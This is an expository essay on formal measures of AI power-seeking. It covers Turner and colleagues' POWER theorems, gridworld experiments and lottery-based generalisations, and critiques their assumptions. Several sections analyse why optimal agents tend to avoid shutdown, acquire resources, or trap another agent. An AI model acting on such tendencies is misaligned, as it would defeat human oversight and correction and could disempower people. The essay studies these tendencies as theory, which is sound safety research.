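# Extending formal measures of power-seeking from toy environments to general world models

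## What a measure of power-seeking is and what it is defined on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its options open and has more money or energy to spend. Researchers call these intermediate goals "power", and formal measures of power-seeking are attempts to state the thesis mathematically. Researchers stated and tested most of these measures on toy environments, which are small, fully specified decision problems whose states and transitions a person could list. The usual example is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. It is much less clear what the measures mean on a general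 model of the world, the kind a capable AI system would need to plan outside a board game.

### The informal claim, and why people wanted a formal one

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once it is unplugged, so letting someone unplug it scores very badly under its own scoring rule, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive. For similar reasons, the robot has grounds to protect its scoring rule from changes and to acquire space, time, energy and matter.

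Later work tends to start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology and resources. He cautioned that we can predict that an agent will pursue these things, but not which specific actions it will take to get them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares this to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can guess who will win but not the program's next move.

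Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power as such hardly appears in either founding paper. Later writers adopted "power" as the umbrella term because staying alive, holding resources and having information all let an agent do more.

Omohundro, who originated this idea, thought it needed no proof. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the chess argument and explain it to friends, and complained that adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares surveyed the same dispute and called the existing arguments "purely philosophical". They cited Marvin Minsky, who had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers. On the other side were writers who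 held that intelligence tends towards ethical behaviour, or that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

A formal model can show which assumption each side of a dispute like that needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into regions and give the agent a utility for the final state of each. They show that an agent indifferent to some region loses nothing by exploiting it, provided that doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect the region. It is safe from that reasoning only if the agent places some value on the region's condition, and maybe not even then. The result holds only as far as the universe resembles a set of independent regions, and they concede that real physics has no such boundaries.

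Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had a similar motive in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They set out to show that the structure of the environment can make agents tend to seek power, even without human instincts. They were responding to critics who had said that fear of power-hungry machines projected those instincts onto software.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the formal approach has succeeded. He reads the theorems as a response to informal arguments that had failed to persuade, and he splits Bostrom's sentence into three claims that need separate support: power would help with many goals, many agents will seek it, and they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is far stronger than the other two. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob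 a bank if he could get away with it. A formalist can reply that his concern for other people is part of his utility function. That reply is reasonable, but it moves the dispute to which utility functions are typical, which the mathematics has to take as an input from outside.

### Reward, utility, policy and discounting

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *reward function* gives a number for each step, usually according to the state the agent is in. The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that the value of a run of rewards is

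r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected value. Discounting matters a lot for power-seeking because gathering resources tends to reduce reward now and increase it later, so an agent with a low γ may not do it.

A *utility function* instead gives a number to each whole outcome, which makes it more flexible. Suppose a robot has two steps, spends each in the kitchen or the hall, and has the goal of visiting both rooms. This goal can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for rooms. Two steps in the kitchen must total zero, so the kitchen reward is zero. The hall reward is zero for the same reason, so one step in each room also totals zero, even though it achieves the goal. Tarsney objects to the theorems from reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, partly because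 they assume discounted sums of rewards and so leave out goals like this one.

### A number, a ranking, a theorem, a test

People use "measure of power-seeking" for at least four different things.

The first is a number assigned to a situation. POWER, as defined by Turner and colleagues, is roughly how well the agent could do from that situation if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals.

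Any numerical measure of power also ranks situations, but many rankings have no natural numerical scale. A ranking doesn't specify how much more power one situation gives than another, and it may leave some pairs unordered. Someone with keys to the kitchen and the hall plausibly has more power than someone with only the kitchen key, because the first person can do everything the second can. But we may not be able to rank a kitchen key against a garden key until we know what the person wants.

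There are also theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals. They show that, in environments of a certain kind, action A is optimal for more goals than action B is. Such a theorem can disagree with a number like POWER, because an average can be high due to a few goals on which the agent does extremely well. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the agent can achieve 9, 0 and 0 on them through the left door and 1, 1 and 1 through the right door. The left door has the higher average, 3 against 1, but the right door is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, for the same reason, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

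A behavioural test puts a particular system in a situation and records what it does. In a very small test, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a single exchange in which the model stated an answer but took no action, and Thorstad himself called the model far from the best. But it is evidence about an actual system, which a theorem about most goals does not provide by itself. To get from "most goals favour this" to "this system will do it", someone has to argue that training selects goals in something like the way the theorem counts them. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function,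 so goals are not chosen at random.

### What the environment can be

All of these, except perhaps the test, need a mathematical environment. The types of environment can be put in a rough order, and a single example, a cleaning robot, can illustrate most of them.

The simplest world model is the finite *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has finitely many states and actions, and a probability for each transition, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot has three states (in the kitchen, in the hall, off) and two actions (stay, move). At each step in the hall, there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody switches it off, and once off it stays off. A table with six rows, one for each combination of state and action, describes this world completely. Turner and colleagues leave the reward in their MDPs unspecified so that they can vary the goal while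 holding the world fixed.

In a *partially observable environment* the agent does not see the state directly and must infer it from observations. Suppose now that the owner is either in or out, and that the robot has only a microphone. With the owner in, the microphone picks up footsteps 80% of the time; with the owner out, 10% of the time, because of the neighbours. If both were equally likely beforehand, one burst of footsteps raises the probability that the owner is in to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. To predict the next observation one chains two rules, first how the state changes and then what it emits, which *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes for a state s and action a as

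P(o′ | s, a) = ∫ Ω(o′ | s′) T(ds′ | s, a)

Here T is the transition rule, s′ is the next state and Ω is the observation rule. For a finite list of states, the integral is a sum. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state. In general, the policy has to use the whole history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds that history can still be useful when the state is fully observed, if the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. For example, a robot that doesn't know the one-in-ten figure has to estimate it by keeping count of what happens in the hall.

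A *history-based environment* specifies only the probability of the next observation given the full sequence of past actions and observations, without using states. For example, a door with a buzzer might open on the nth press exactly when n is a prime number. This rule is well defined on histories, but no finite set of hidden states can reproduce it. Any history-based environment can be turned into an MDP by treating each history as a state, but then no state ever occurs twice, and with two actions and two possible observations there are over a trillion possible histories of twenty steps. Arguments that rely on returning to a state, or on comparing similar regions of the state graph, are therefore hard to apply.

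The class of *all computable environments* differs from the earlier steps because it is a collection of environments rather than a single one. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including the buzzer and the six-line table. The agent does not know which program describes its environment. Footsteps every morning for ninety-nine days are equally consistent with a program in which the owner always comes home and one in which the owner leaves for good on day one hundred. Any measure of power for this class therefore needs a weighting over programs as well as over goals, and two people with different weightings may get different answers.

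### World models, written and learned

An environment is whatever produces the observations, and a world model is a representation of that environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one, and defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers can report strong progress under one meaning of the term and remain incomparable under another. The broadest reading is the useful one for asking how far a measure of power extends. It counts as a world model any representation that predicts what an agent will observe, given its history and its actions, including the robot's six-line table, a neural network, or a weighted mixture of a million programs.

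Whether a model is written by hand or learned makes a large practical difference. Someone who writes the table by hand can see that "off" is a dead end, swap the kitchen and the hall to check whether the table still matches, and sum over every state. A learned model is a set of parameters fitted to recorded data. For example, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) prompts a language model with the task, the interaction history, the current observation and the action just taken in a text game called ScienceWorld, and instructs it to predict the next observation as text. There is no list of states to inspect, so checking whether two situations offer the same options requires sampling continuations and comparing them. Some models combine both approaches. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines its subject as "learned or hybrid" and leaves open whether the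 internal state consists of pixels, objects, physical variables or something no human has a name for.

A measure computed on a model measures power *in the model*, wherever the model came from. If the robot's model omits the chance that someone will switch the robot off in the hall, then avoiding the hall preserves no power in that model.

### Four senses of "general"

Bostrom's sentence mentions a wide range of situations, a wide range of goals and many intelligent agents. A result can be general in any one of these respects without being general in the others.

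Results differ in how general a class of *environments* they cover and in what they require of the environments in each class. The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover only finite MDPs with certain symmetries, where one part of the environment contains a copy of what another part offers.

Over *goals*, the question is whether the result covers only rewards on states or any utility function over outcomes, and whether it still holds when the goal distribution (the probabilities assigned to the various goals) changes. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes, and his results hold for every goal distribution that treats the outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and gives probability zero to having no preferences at all. But his results are for finite decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that always come to an end, so he has changed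 the type of environment as well as widened the goals.

Most of the mathematics assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption", and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in high-dimensional environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies and to partially observable tasks, but they have not proved this.

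The last sense, which Bostrom had no reason to mention, is whether anyone can *compute* the measure. A definition may apply to every environment and still be of no use for a particular system. The most direct way to estimate an average over goals is to sample, say, a thousand goals and find the best policy for each. A computer can do this almost instantly for an environment defined by a six-line table. When the environment is a language model simulating a text game, finding the provably best policy for even one goal is already infeasible, except in very short games.

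## POWER in small Markov decision processes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved their theorems in a universe of separate regions that also has very specific rules for resources. At every step the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and a region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Regions affect one another only through the pool.

Suppose the agent can score at most 10 in the rest of the universe without the resources of some region, and 14 with them, and that extracting those resources replaces any that it borrows from elsewhere. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. The same holds if the agent does care, as long as the region's best and worst states differ by less than 4 in the agent's scoring. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", whose regions are strings of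 bits. The agent wants 1s in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip one. If the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

They describe these proofs as not mathematically difficult. The modeller has already done the hard part by deciding what counts as a resource and which actions each resource unlocks. Neither a gridworld nor a learned model comes with such a list. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build instead on the framework of Turner and colleagues, which doesn't require anyone to specify the resources.

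### The definition of POWER

In a finite MDP, Turner and colleagues draw the reward function R at random from a goal distribution D. For each R and each state s, let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from s. POWER is a corrected version of the average of V*(s) over D:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their total into a weighted average. If every state has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, V* is 10, subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. Without this factor, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

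POWER can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. It reaches that maximum if the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. Turner and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can certainly move from either of two states to the other in a single step, then POWER at the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound matters a lot for gridworlds. When γ is close to 1, the agent loses almost no POWER by making a move it can immediately undo, so large differences in POWER come from moves it can't quickly undo, such as switching itself off.

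### One permanent state against three

Suppose a robot can switch off permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it enters a hall, and on the next step it must choose one of three rooms, where it remains forever. The goal distribution gives each state an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Once the robot is off, every future reward equals R(off), so their weighted average is also R(off) at every discount rate. POWER in the off state is therefore the mean of R(off), which is 1/2. From the hall, the robot goes to the best of the three rooms. The expected maximum of n independent uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so POWER in the hall is 3/4 at every discount rate.

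The probability that staying on is optimal takes one more step to work out. On the same normalised scale, switching off is worth R(off), and staying on is worth

(1 − γ) R(hall) + γM

where M is the reward of the best room. Since R(off) is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the expected value of the expression above, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. For a robot with γ of 0.9 this is 0.725, and it approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. A robot that cares about little beyond the next step mostly compares the hall with being off, and for that robot the probability is close to a half.

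These numbers depend on the goal distribution. If D always gives a reward of 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, the off state has the maximum possible POWER, and switching off is always optimal. Turner and colleagues wanted to compare states without picking one distribution, so they looked to the structure of the environment.

### Copies of options

Their main tool is the *visit distribution*, which gives the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in each state, for a given policy and starting state. Suppose γ is 1/2 and a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen. It spends 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted steps in the kitchen and 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 in the hall. For any reward function, the value of this policy is 4/3 × R(kitchen) + 2/3 × R(hall). This formula separates the visit distribution, which comes from the environment and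 the policy, from the rewards, which come from the goal.

The set F(s) of all visit distributions available from a state s is then a list of the agent's options there. Some options never matter. For example, if the robot can also stay put in either place, alternating is never strictly better than settling in one of them (moving there first if necessary). Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can ignore many of them in their theorems.

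F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if there is a way to swap some pairs of states that turns every visit distribution in F(s′) into one in F(s). In the paper's example, the agent can go left or right into a small area with an entrance and two further states. On the right it can stay in either of those two states, but on the left it can stay in only one. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right, where it also has an extra option.

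"Most" also needs a precise definition. The orbit of a goal distribution is the set of all versions of it obtained by reassigning the rewards among the states. State s has at least as much POWER as s′ *for most distributions* if, in every orbit, at least as many members give s strictly more POWER as give s′ strictly more, so "most" can mean exactly half.

The two main theorems are:

1. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then at every discount rate s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions.
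2. Suppose that, at state s, the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with action a′. If a′ never leads back to s, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an action with identical effects, then a is also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions.

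In both cases, if the larger set has a non-dominated option left over after the match, the reverse statement fails at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the reward swap. If s′ has more POWER under some distribution, swapping the rewards produces another member of the same orbit under which s has more. Different distributions produce different results when swapped, so the members under which s′ has more POWER cannot outnumber those under which s has more.

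The match breaks easily. Neither theorem covers the robot with the three rooms at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. A robot that switches off stays in one state from then on, but a robot that stays on must first spend one step in the hall, and no relabelling turns one pattern into the other. If the robot could also wait in the hall forever, swapping "off" with "hall" would produce a copy and both theorems would apply. POWER in the hall would also rise to 4/5, because the robot would be choosing the best of four places. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems need "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

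### Patient agents and shutdown

The usual argument about shutdown therefore relies on another theorem, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, a single step in the hall makes no difference, because only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a *recurrent state distribution*. The robot that switches off has one possible distribution, in which it is always off. The robot that stays on has three, one for each room, so its set of distributions contains a copy of the switched-off robot's.

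By this theorem, for most distributions, an average-reward agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set of long-run patterns as in the smaller one, provided the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other non-dominated pattern. A corollary is that if the agent can avoid shutdown by reaching another state in which it could remain forever, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to end up somewhere other than the off state. With two or more such alternatives, the tendency is strict in the sense above. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left means an immediate "game over" and other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns, it is better not to move left under most reward functions on the game's states, even though few of these functions resemble the real scoring rule.

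The robot example shows why. Any four different values can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest value in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. A robot that maximizes average reward therefore stays on in three quarters of the cases, whatever the four values are.

The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not which route it takes. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state from which three final states are reachable, while another leads to a state from which only two of those three are reachable. With uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for every goal that favours one of the two shared final states. The conclusion also holds for actions when they lead to separate sets of long-run patterns,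 as at a fork where the roads never rejoin. The theorem is also stated for average reward, which is the limiting case γ = 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 persists for γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left a similar link for the probability of being optimal to future work.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting permutations. He imagines an agent that values being off at 3, two states in one room at 2, and two states in another room at 1. This agent wants to switch itself off. It would not want to if its values were permuted so that a state in one of the rooms was worth 3. But Thorstad calls facts about permuted values "motivationally inert", because the agent maximises the values it has. He finds them most useful as a claim about luck, namely that slightly different training could have given the agent a permuted version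 of its goal, and most of those versions would make it avoid shutdown.

If somebody trains a robot to keep the kitchen clean, a random permutation of its reward might reward a dirty kitchen on one side of the room and a clean hall on the other. Training could well produce the wrong goal, but there is no reason to think it would produce every permuted goal equally often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight all members of an orbit (the set of permutations of a reward function) equally, and that some may be more likely than others in practice.

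### POWER on gridworlds

The theorems compare states but don't give the size of the differences. Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI computed actual POWER values on gridworlds in the post series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. In the single-agent experiments, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. They drew a reward for each cell independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, found an optimal policy for each sampled reward function, and averaged the results.

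On a 3×3 grid, the centre had more POWER than the edges or corners. In a maze of 31 cells, a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. This follows almost directly from the definition, because at such a low γ POWER is roughly the expected reward of the best cell within one step, counting the current one. That gives about 2/3 at a dead end with two options, 3/4 in a corridor with three, and 4/5 at a three-way junction with four. With a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), the highest values moved to a few cells near the centre of the maze. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, POWER likewise depended on local position at γ = 0.1 and on global position at γ = 0.99.

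Harris took this concentration of POWER as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete over the few best positions. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the concentration is only relative, and a heat map can show a bright centre even when POWER hardly depends on where the agent stands. An agent alone in the maze can undo every move, so by the bound on reversible moves, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, POWER in every cell approaches 31/32, the expected reward of the best of 31 cells.

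With two agents, the definition of POWER has to change, because the best value one agent can get depends on what the other does. If both play optimally against each other, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither agent can improve on alone. An environment can have several equilibria, so the original definition would not give a unique answer. Harris and colleagues avoided this by fixing the order in which the agents learn. Agent H, which represents a human, learns an optimal policy for each of its reward functions while agent A, which represents an AI, moves at random. H's policies then stay fixed while A learns the best response to each. Each agent's POWER is its average normalised value when both follow the policies they learned, although H's were optimal only while A moved at random. This setup is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people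 do that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

On the 3×3 grid, the two agents, H and A, have 81 joint positions. When their rewards were always identical, they had the same POWER in every position. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across positions was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The POWER correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between the agents' rewards was about 0.2. To get intermediate reward correlations, the experimenters gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise, and they caution that the threshold depends on this choice.

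The result for independent goals depends heavily on how a goal is defined. Rewards are attached to the agents' *joint* positions, so each time A moves, H faces a new set of rewards for the cells around it. A typical goal for H therefore depends as much on where A stands as on where H stands. The agents could pass through each other on the 3×3 grid, so if each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment shows that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict without physical contact, but only if those goals concern something both agents influence.

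Harris and colleagues then put the two agents in the maze, which gave 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions, and always gave them independent goals. Misalignment appeared again at both short and long horizons. Next they forbade the agents to share a cell, which left 930 joint positions. This reduced misalignment between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they were adjacent and so both did better to keep apart, but it increased misalignment between far-sighted agents. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze, and H's POWER was low in those positions. Signs of this blocking option emerged fairly abruptly as γ increased.

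The blocking result is more interesting than the negative correlations because no rule specified trapping the other agent, and the experimenters could trace how the trap worked. But it comes from one corridor in one maze. Harris presents these findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of experiments. Harris also reports that the policy A follows before it learns can change the results fairly strongly.

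### What the proofs assume

The theorems of Turner and colleagues require finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the state, an agent that sees the state, a perfectly optimal policy, and an exact copy of one set of options inside another. They allow chance events in the environment. POWER also requires a goal distribution with bounded rewards, though the results about which actions are optimal do not need the bound.

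Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold without the assumptions of finiteness and full observation, but they don't prove this, and they leave partial observability to future work. Their theorems also don't cover effects on other agents. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

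They also defined a version of POWER for agents that can't find the best policy. They did this because a person who buys a lottery ticket has some policy that picks the winning numbers, but we wouldn't normally say that this person has the power to win. The modified definition replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually produce for a given goal.

In their example, an agent first goes left or right. The left leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right leads to three, but only one is easy to reach, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. Under the original definition, the agent has more POWER on the right for most reward distributions. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions has more modified POWER on the left. At the starting point, with uniformly distributed rewards, an agent's modified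 POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

This seems closer to what people mean by power, but it requires a full description of how the agent turns goals into behaviour, which we don't have for most systems we'd like to apply the measure to. Turner and colleagues define this version but don't extend their main theorems to it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later proved related results for a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures.

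Exact symmetry may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a toy environment. Turner and colleagues hope for regularity in larger environments, for example when a robot can move between three similar rooms, but they warn that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to satisfy. Even a small chance of failure can break the symmetry. If each attempt by the robot in the hall to enter a room fails one time in a hundred, and sends it to one of the other two rooms at random, POWER in the hall barely changes, from 0.75 to about 0.746. But the shutdown theorem no longer applies, because no relabelling can turn the certain outcome of shutting down into the uncertain outcome of trying to enter a room. Turner and colleagues leave sets of options that are only "almost similar" to future work.

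## Dropping the Markov, full-observation and optimality assumptions

The formula for POWER uses the states of an MDP, their rewards and a discount rate. The theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals don't depend on any of these, and by 2022 Turner and his co-authors had removed most of the original assumptions.

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an early post on this work, lists the assumptions behind the first version of the theorems. The agent behaved optimally and cared only about its average reward over an unlimited future. The environment was finite, deterministic, Markov and fully observable, and each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. By the time of the post, the theorems also covered agents that discount the future, stochastic environments, and environments where the next state depends on a fixed number of past steps.

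Handling memory only required redefining the states. Suppose a door opens only for a robot that has spent its last two steps in the hall. The next state then depends on the last two states, so the environment isn't Markov. Treating each pair of successive states as a single state makes it Markov, and turns the robot's three states into up to nine pairs. This works for any fixed length of memory, but not for the buzzer that responds to prime numbers of presses.

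### From states to lotteries

In 2021 Turner also removed the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. He had expected this to be very hard, but once he saw what the proofs depended on, he worked out the basics in a half-hour conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth.

The proofs depend on lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One can write a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and a goal as a list of utilities in the same order. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the expected utility. For example, suppose a policy leaves the robot in a clean kitchen with probability 0.9 and switched off with probability 0.1. If the goal assigns utility 10 to the clean kitchen and 2 to being off, the lottery's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

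Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about, and let A be the ones that remain available after a certain first action. That action is optimal exactly when A contains a best lottery in C. If the goal u comes from a distribution D, the probability of this is

Pr( max a·u over all a in A ≥ max c·u over all c in C )

where a·u is the expected utility of lottery a. No states appear in this formula. In a history-based environment with a fixed number of steps, Turner takes an outcome to be the complete sequence of observations. Each policy then produces a lottery over such sequences, and anything the agent can't see only affects the probabilities. An MDP is just one way to generate sets of lotteries.

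The sets of lotteries must be finite, which they are if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps. Turner suspects finiteness isn't essential, but a few key results no longer hold without it, because an infinite set may have no best member and it isn't clear which of its options count as dominated. He argues that finite sets may be enough in practice because a finite mind can only consider finitely many outcomes.

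### The webcam and the counting law

In Turner's main example, an agent looks through a webcam at a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels. At each of 50 steps, it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", meaning its later actions have no effect on what the camera shows. Any other first action leaves it free to flip pixels until the end. A goal assigns a utility to every possible sequence of images.

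After the fatal flip, only one sequence of images can follow. If the agent flips pixel 2 first, it then chooses among 10,000 pixels 49 more times. Each series of choices produces a different sequence of images, so the agent can produce 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, sequences.

Turner uses a counting law to get from this number to a claim about goals. B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps of outcomes that each turn A into a different part of B and leave the other copies and the full set of options unchanged. Every goal has an orbit, which is the set of variants produced by permuting outcomes. If k variants in the orbit favour A over B, applying one of the swaps to each of them gives k variants that favour B, and each of the other swaps gives k more.

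No variant turns up twice. In the webcam example, a variant that favours the fatal flip gives its highest utility to the dead sequence. Swapping the dead sequence with another one moves the highest utility there, so each choice of partner produces a different variant. At least nk variants therefore favour B, and A is better in at most one variant out of every n + 1. B is at least as good as A in a share of at least

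n/(n + 1)

For the robot choosing between the off state and three rooms, n is 3, and the law gives three quarters, the same result as listing all 24 orderings. For the webcam, n is 10¹⁹⁶. Turner and colleagues had asked whether having several copies guarantees a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proved that it does.

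The law also covers less drastic losses than death. If flipping pixel 1 left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, it could still produce 2⁴⁹ sequences, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The set available after flipping pixel 2 contains roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of that smaller set. (Turner's figure is 10¹⁸², because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ before dividing.)

These enormous numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. They come from counting every way of assigning utilities to videos, and nearly all of these are goals nobody would have, such as caring whether one pixel is black at step 17 unless another is white at step 30. The count gives a probability only if all the variants are equally likely. If simpler goals are more likely, the conclusion may not follow. Picking out one of N variants takes about log₂ N extra bits of description, and if each extra bit halves a goal's probability,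 all N variants together may be no more probable than the original goal.

Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Suppose that after flipping pixel 1 the agent also sees an orange or a purple light, each with probability 1/2, and that after flipping pixel 2 it sees a red, green or blue light, each with probability 1/3. No reassignment of outcomes can turn a lottery with two equal chances into one with three, so the law doesn't apply, however many more options the agent has after flipping pixel 2. Turner accepts this and says a theorem without the restriction would prove far too much.

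This limits how much dropping full observation extends the theorems. An agent that can't see the state usually faces lotteries even if the environment is deterministic, because it doesn't know which state it started in. Suppose the robot's microphone picks up footsteps 80% of the time behind one door and 10% behind another. Then no swap of histories turns the options behind one door into those behind the other. The webcam example avoids this because the agent always knows what its actions will do. The theorems allow partially observable environments, but they yield a conclusion about one only if its probabilities match exactly.

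Some evidence suggests that the tendency can survive without exact copies. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. When experimenters replaced the scoring rule with random numbers and made such a program play against itself at different search depths, the version that looked further ahead consistently won. It tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain one of the highest random scores. Chess is far bigger than a gridworld and its branches are irregular, but random scores are a very particular kind of goal, in which similar positions have unrelated values.

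### Three kinds of goal

Turner then kept the environment fixed and changed what the goals were about. The numbers are easier to follow with a 2 × 2-pixel camera, again over 50 steps.

| What the goal assigns utility to | Options after the fatal flip | Options after flipping pixel 2 | Share of variants for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but at most about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
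| The final image | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| The sequence of actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | No majority: each flip is strictly better equally often |

The middle row is the MDP case, whose reward functions can't express most goals about sequences. In this version the agent stays forever in the final state it reaches, so if it maximises average reward, only that state matters. Turner counts 16 living final states because four black-or-white pixels can show 16 patterns, but only 8 are reachable if each step must flip exactly one pixel, because the number of black pixels after a fixed number of steps is then either always odd or always even. The guarantee is therefore 8/9, unless the agent may also leave the image unchanged. Either way, it is far weaker than the guarantee for sequences of images.

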